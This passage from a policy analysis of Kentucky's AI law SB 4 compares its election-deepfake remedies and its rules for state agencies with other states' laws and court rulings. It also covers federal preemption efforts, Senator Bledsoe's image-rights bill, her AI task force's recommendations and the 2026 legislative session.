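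| Fakes covered | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Audio, video |
| Technology | Adversarial networks "or other digital technology" | Same | Adversarial networks only |
| Print and post | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Period before election | 30 days (primary), 60 days (general) | 45 days | 45 days |
| Court order | Ban on publication | Ban on publication | Disclosure |
| Damages | Yes | Yes | No |

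Lawmakers adopted no amendment except the House substitute, so the version that the Senate passed should match the one Bledsoe introduced, and every difference between the last two columns dates from the substitute. The Kentucky General Assembly's summary of the substitute mentions only new definitions, protection for trade secrets and "technical changes", without saying that the remedy is different.

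Removing election officers is the oddest of these changes, because Adams had argued the year before that a fake of an election official could do more harm than a fake of a candidate. He made that argument in KET's *Guarding Elections Against A.I*, a public television report that mistakenly described the 2024 bill as law. He expected a ban on impersonating officials to hold up in court, but called rules about candidates "a lot trickier" because the First Amendment protects some parody and impersonation. SB 4 ended up with only the rules about candidates, though its emergency clause still declares that protecting "candidates and election officers" is critically important.

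Williams also voted against the House's version of the bill. Adams wanted lawmakers to return to the issue in later sessions.

### Other states' laws in court

Many states have passed laws on election deepfakes, and the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found bipartisan support in every state that had done so. Some states require advertisers to disclose their use of AI without a candidate having to win a lawsuit first. For example, a bill that Tennessee's legislature passed in 2026 requires a disclaimer on political advertisements made wholly or partly with generative AI, according to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026).

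California went further than Kentucky with Assembly Bill 2839, which let candidates, officials, and people who received deceptive election content sue for damages and for orders to stop its distribution. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and held in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment. That month he also ruled against a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

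The version of SB 4 that the Senate first passed shared the main weakness of the first of those laws because it let courts suppress political speech. The enacted version is easier to defend, but a labeling requirement can also fail in court. In 2024 Mendez objected to California's label for parody videos because it had to be so large that it could fill the screen. At that stage, he left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only messages. Kentucky's flexible disclosure standard avoids the size problem but leaves sponsors less certain about what will satisfy a judge.

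Minnesota makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes to injure a candidate or influence an election. In January 2025 a federal judge declined to suspend that law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. X brought its own challenge three months later. Later rulings may have changed the legal position in California or Minnesota, and decisions from those states do not bind Kentucky courts.

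Kentucky held no regular elections in 2025, so the first regular elections under SB 4's election provisions were the primary of 19 May 2026 and the general election of 3 November. It is unclear whether any candidate used the provisions. A candidate would file a claim in their home county, and the law does not require courts or candidates to report such cases to the state.

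## Other states' AI laws and Bledsoe's call for federal rules on business

Apart from its election provisions, SB 4 does not regulate private business. If a large landlord in Lexington rated rental applicants with software much like the benefits agency's scoring tool, SB 4 would not require it to give them a disclaimer, explanation or appeal, however much it relied on the score. Fair housing law would still apply, and federal credit-reporting law may require a notice if a screening company supplied the score, but neither was written with AI in mind. A law that Colorado passed in 2024 would give the same applicants notice, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal.

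### How SB 4 compares

Connecticut's Public Act 23-16, passed in 2023, is an early law that resembles the half of SB 4 covering state agencies. It requires the state to publish a yearly inventory of its agencies' AI systems. Before using a system, agencies must also check that it will not discriminate unlawfully or have a disparate impact, meaning that it hurts one group more than others, even unintentionally. SB 4 requires neither a public inventory nor an expressly defined test before use, but it does more for individuals by providing for disclaimers and appeals, which Connecticut's act lacks.

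New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024 and amended in 2025, also relies on a public inventory. Unlike SB 4, it bars agencies from using AI to displace state employees or weaken their union contracts.

Of the other states' AI laws, Colorado's SB 24-205 is the closest to SB 4 in wording, with a nearly identical definition of high-risk AI, but it differs the most in scope. Kentucky's drafters seem to have taken a definition that Colorado wrote mainly for business and applied it to government. Under Colorado's law, a landlord using high-risk AI to screen applicants would have to tell them about the software before deciding. After rejecting an applicant, the landlord would have to give the main reasons, let the applicant correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

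Texas's HB 149 regulates business more lightly. It bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, including unlawful discrimination, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. If the landlord's software accidentally rejected more applicants from one group, the landlord would probably not have broken this law. Texas agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but the act creates no general right to appeal.

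| Law | Who must comply | What triggers the main duties | What people are told | Appeal | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky SB 4 (agency rules) | State agencies | AI in decisions or public information; more duties if high-risk | Disclaimer | Yes, for consequential decisions | COT |
| Connecticut PA 23-16 | State agencies | An agency's use of AI | Public inventory | No | State administrators |
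| New York LOADinG Act | State agencies | Automated decision tools | Public inventory | No | State administrators |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of AI, mainly businesses | High-risk AI in consequential decisions | Notice beforehand, reasons after a refusal | Yes | Attorney general |
| Texas HB 149 | Businesses and agencies | Banned purposes; public-facing agency AI | Notice of an agency's AI | No | Attorney general |

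The main difference in enforcement is how independent the enforcer is. COT polices agencies in its own branch of government, while the attorneys general of Colorado and Texas can sue outside companies. Neither state's law lets applicants sue under it, so the landlord's applicants would depend on the attorney general.

Texas's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Colorado's legislature delayed the start of its law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and the law had not yet taken effect in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Colorado may have changed the law again since then, so the table shows what the state passed in 2024, which may differ from its rules in December 2026.

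### The argument for leaving business to Congress

When the state Senate passed SB 4 in February 2025, Bledsoe called on Congress to be "proactive in establishing a framework within the private sector". She wanted it to promote efficiency and innovation, "but most importantly safety of American citizens and their privacy", according to Kentucky Senate Republicans. She has not asked Kentucky to copy Colorado, though she did not explain in that statement why Congress should write the law instead of Kentucky.

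The Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, a business group, made the fullest argument on that point. Kate Shanks, its senior vice president of public affairs, told Bledsoe's second task force in June 2025 that conflicting state laws would raise companies' costs at the expense of wages, hiring and innovation. She cited research that put the cost of inconsistent data privacy rules at up to $112 billion a year, as reported in Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe Leads Kentucky AI Task Force Into Second Phase* (2025). If Kentucky did legislate, the Chamber wanted it to move in small steps, consult industry and avoid conflicts with existing law.

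The $112 billion figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It matches the high end of a 2022 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, of what state privacy laws, not AI laws, could cost businesses if Congress did not act. The task force's report, by Mays Bledsoe and Bray, also records testimony that most state AI legislation at that point only set up a task force, and in mid-2025 a patchwork of state AI laws was still mostly a prediction.

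WYSU's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (March 2026) reported that states had passed dozens of AI laws, including rules on child safety, because Congress had not acted. A company that screens tenants in ten states has good reason to want one set of rules. Small firms may have more reason than large ones, since they have fewer lawyers. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, similarly warned the task force that compliance costs could keep AI start-ups out of the market.

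But data privacy is also the best argument against waiting. Congress debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, and Kentucky eventually wrote its own, which took effect in January 2026. Kentucky borrowed heavily from Virginia's law, which shows that states can limit a patchwork by copying each other. If Kentucky had waited for Congress, its residents would still have no general privacy law. Waiting for a federal AI law harms people such as the landlord's applicants, who may never learn that software ranked them.

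A federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could set a single standard that overrides stricter state laws, a form of federal preemption. Bledsoe's statement is consistent with both. The Chamber's complaint about conflicting rules is an argument for a single standard.

### Federal attempts to block state laws

The first serious attempt at federal preemption was a budget bill that the US House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal standard to replace them. The AI provision came from a committee chaired by Kentucky congressman Brett Guthrie. *Kentucky is among the states stepping into AI regulation* (James, 2025) reports Guthrie's argument that 50 sets of rules would be difficult even for the federal government, which wanted to use AI itself. He said the intent was a national standard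 but conceded, "We're still working on the guardrail".

It was uncertain whether the ban would have applied to SB 4. *Kentucky AI work continues, despite uncertainty stemming from federal spending bill* (James, 2025) reports that COT's head, Jim Barnhart, thought it "premature" to say. The House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems and had no clear exception for a state's own agencies. Read literally, it could have stopped Kentucky from enforcing SB 4's rules on disclaimers and risk management. Kentucky would have had a good argument against that reading based on *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), in which the US Supreme Court required unmistakably clear language before it would read a federal law as limiting a state's control over its own local governments. COT could probably also have kept its policy as a matter of ordinary management.

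The election half of SB 4 was more exposed to the ban because it binds private sponsors. The ban exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology, but Kentucky's House had narrowed the deepfake remedy to fakes made with neural networks, which made the section look more like a law about AI.

Senators first tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing funds. On 1 July 2025 they voted 99–1 to remove the ban, so no court considered whether it was constitutional. A document published by the New York State Senate had argued that it probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

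On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. WUKY's *Trump bars state action on AI* (2025) reported that the order could limit what Kentucky lawmakers considered in their next session. The headline overstates the order's legal force, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Trump instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

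For Kentucky, the most important part of the order is a list of subjects that the draft law should leave to the states. One is state governments' own purchase and use of AI, which is the subject of most of SB 4. Another is child safety. That exemption has made rules on companion chatbots a safer choice for state lawmakers, according to *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, an analysis by the government relations firm MultiState. Election deepfakes are not on the list. The exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits or the funding threat, though a suit over how Kentucky runs its own agencies seems unlikely.

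In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their own safety and discrimination rules for AI. Bloomberg Government reported that lawmakers in several states with such laws objected. If the proposal followed the order's instructions, it would leave SB 4's agency rules alone but could override a Kentucky law modelled on Colorado's. Two days before the White House's request, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office had announced a draft bill to turn the order into "one rulebook" (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 ban, Blackburn's draft included federal protections for children, creators and others.

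The administration also directly pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). This does not require a vote in Congress, and it matters in a state like Kentucky, where Republicans control both chambers of the legislature.

Eighteen months after Bledsoe's appeal, Congress had not created the federal framework she asked for. In September 2026, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found members more willing to regulate AI development but no quick path to a law. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

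### Bledsoe's position on preemption

Bledsoe's public statements show that she wants federal rules for business, but no statement for or against preempting state rules is easy to find in print. When WUKY interviewed her in June 2025, while the ten-year ban was before Congress, the remarks it quoted were about data, energy and land use. The Chamber discussed the ban at that month's task force meeting, but her comments in the press release on the meeting didn't take a position on it. She also discussed the ban with a KET host, according to PBS's *KY Congressman Discusses Ban on States Enforcing AI Policy*, and may have given her view there.

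Others in her party have been clearer. Horn reported in the Lexington Herald-Leader article *Kentucky's Senate candidates divided on how to handle artificial intelligence* that most of the Republicans running for McConnell's US Senate seat supported preempting state AI rules. Bledsoe's record is mixed. She appealed to Congress for federal rules, but she also sponsored a state law that lets candidates sue private sponsors, and in the same session proposed another state rule for private conduct.

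### Senate Bill 7 and the right to one's image

That proposal was Senate Bill 7 of 2025. It would have given everyone a property right in images of their unclothed body and let them sue anyone who used such an image commercially without consent. Because it was a property right, people could have transferred it. The bill also covered the dead, and it exempted legitimate journalism, art and entertainment.

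AI was part of the bill's purpose from the start, but only an amendment Bledsoe filed on 4 March 2025 expressly covered computer-generated images. The amendment also limited lawsuits to Kentucky residents and shielded internet providers, search engines and cloud services. In Kentucky Senate Republicans' *Bledsoe's Right of Publicity Act Passes Senate* (2025), she argued that AI could now fabricate false images "with terrifying accuracy" and that nobody "should have to fight to reclaim ownership of their likeness".

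The bill dealt only with commercial use, so it would have helped a woman whose face appeared on a fake nude in an advertisement, but probably not a teenager whose classmate shared one to humiliate her. Congress addressed the second kind of case two months later with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

SB 7 drew wider support than SB 4. The Senate passed it 38–0 on 5 March, and its co-sponsors included Rawlings and Funke Frommeyer, who both voted against the final version of SB 4. The House received it the next day and took no further action, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 7* (2025).

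The introduction of SB 7 marked a partial change of mind for Bledsoe, who in November 2024 had advised lawmakers to wait for the courts before legislating on individual likeness. By October 2025 she was leading a task force discussion of the bill. She explained that state law, not federal law, creates the right to control one's image, and encouraged members to study the bill before the 2026 session.

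### The second task force

The 2025 task force began as Senate Concurrent Resolution 142, introduced on 6 March, which would have set up a "Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium Task Force" to develop AI solutions and promote AI literacy, among other aims. LegiPlex's *Kentucky 2025 Regular Session All Bills* lists no action on the resolution after its referral to committee on 11 March. On 30 May the Legislative Research Commission set up a panel to study the same issues, again with Bledsoe and Bray as co-chairs.

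It met monthly from June to November and spent much of its time on uses of AI that SB 4 does not cover. In October, social workers testified that therapy chatbots are unlicensed, do not follow the rules on reporting abuse and might not keep conversations private. University of Kentucky researchers asked for access to Medicaid data to identify patients at high risk of disease.

Data centres took up much of the August and September meetings. The company that owns two of the state's largest electric utilities had requests in its pipeline for about 8.5 gigawatts of new demand, two-thirds of it from data centres. The other witnesses on the subject came from an investment firm, a nuclear fuel company it backs, and a technology trade association. The task force's report lists no witnesses from the communities that have opposed data centres.

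The panel approved ten recommendations on 13 November 2025. One concerned the AI policy for state agencies. The other nine asked the legislature to:

- strengthen the state's consumer data privacy law as AI changes how companies collect data;
- protect minors on social media;
- work with professional boards on when and how their members should use AI;
- help researchers share and study Medicaid data;
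- consider rules on where data centres may locate;
- deal with their demand for water and power;
- create an AI work group of governments, schools, health care providers, industry and citizens;
- give existing legislative committees responsibility for AI;
- urge Kentucky's members of Congress to work on national policies.

The last of these covers image rights, consumer protection, retailers' use of data to set prices, and the burden of differing state laws on small businesses. *Protecting kids, planning for data centers among AI issues* (Horsley, 2025) reports that Bray said some members' suggestions were better suited to the federal level. But the first item on the list would tighten a state law that binds private companies, so the task force did not leave the regulation of business entirely to Congress. It also asked Congress to act on image rights only a month after Bledsoe had promoted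 a state bill on the subject.

Most of the recommendations only ask the legislature to "consider" a policy, so they commit lawmakers to very little. Bledsoe told colleagues that the wording was deliberately broad so they could use the list "as legislation moving forward", WUKY reported. The co-chairs' report also describes the recommendations as restatements of compelling testimony, so they show which witnesses persuaded the panel more than they show the panel's own conclusions. Bledsoe called the two years of meetings a "wonderful tool" for educating legislators, according to lexingtonky.news' *AI task force advances recommendations for legislative session*.

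### The 2026 session and plans for 2027

Bledsoe did not follow the list with an AI bill of her own. The Kentucky General Assembly credits her as the lead sponsor of three bills in 2026: SB 68 on executive branch agencies, SB 76 on local licence fees and taxes, and SB 192 on local entities. According to the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 68* (2026), the first bill dealt with who may be excluded from the Kentucky Horse Park and, after a House amendment, with appointments to a council on geographic data. She did not reintroduce her image-rights bill under her own name.

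Other legislators filed bills on parts of the agenda. Rep. Matt Lockett, who had shown the task force a draft bill on social media and children, introduced a bill on addictive online platforms. Senators Tichenor and Herron and Rep. Stalker each filed a bill on data centres. Rep. Kulkarni proposed a bill on the use of algorithms to set residential rents, which would have come closer to regulating private businesses' software than anything in SB 4.

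Bledsoe kept speaking on the subject, including in a February 2026 interview with the University of Kentucky about responsible AI development. She does not appear to have announced an AI bill for 2027, but Rep. Adrielle Camuel, a Lexington Democrat, has. Camuel's planned bill would confirm that AI cannot count as a person or shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.
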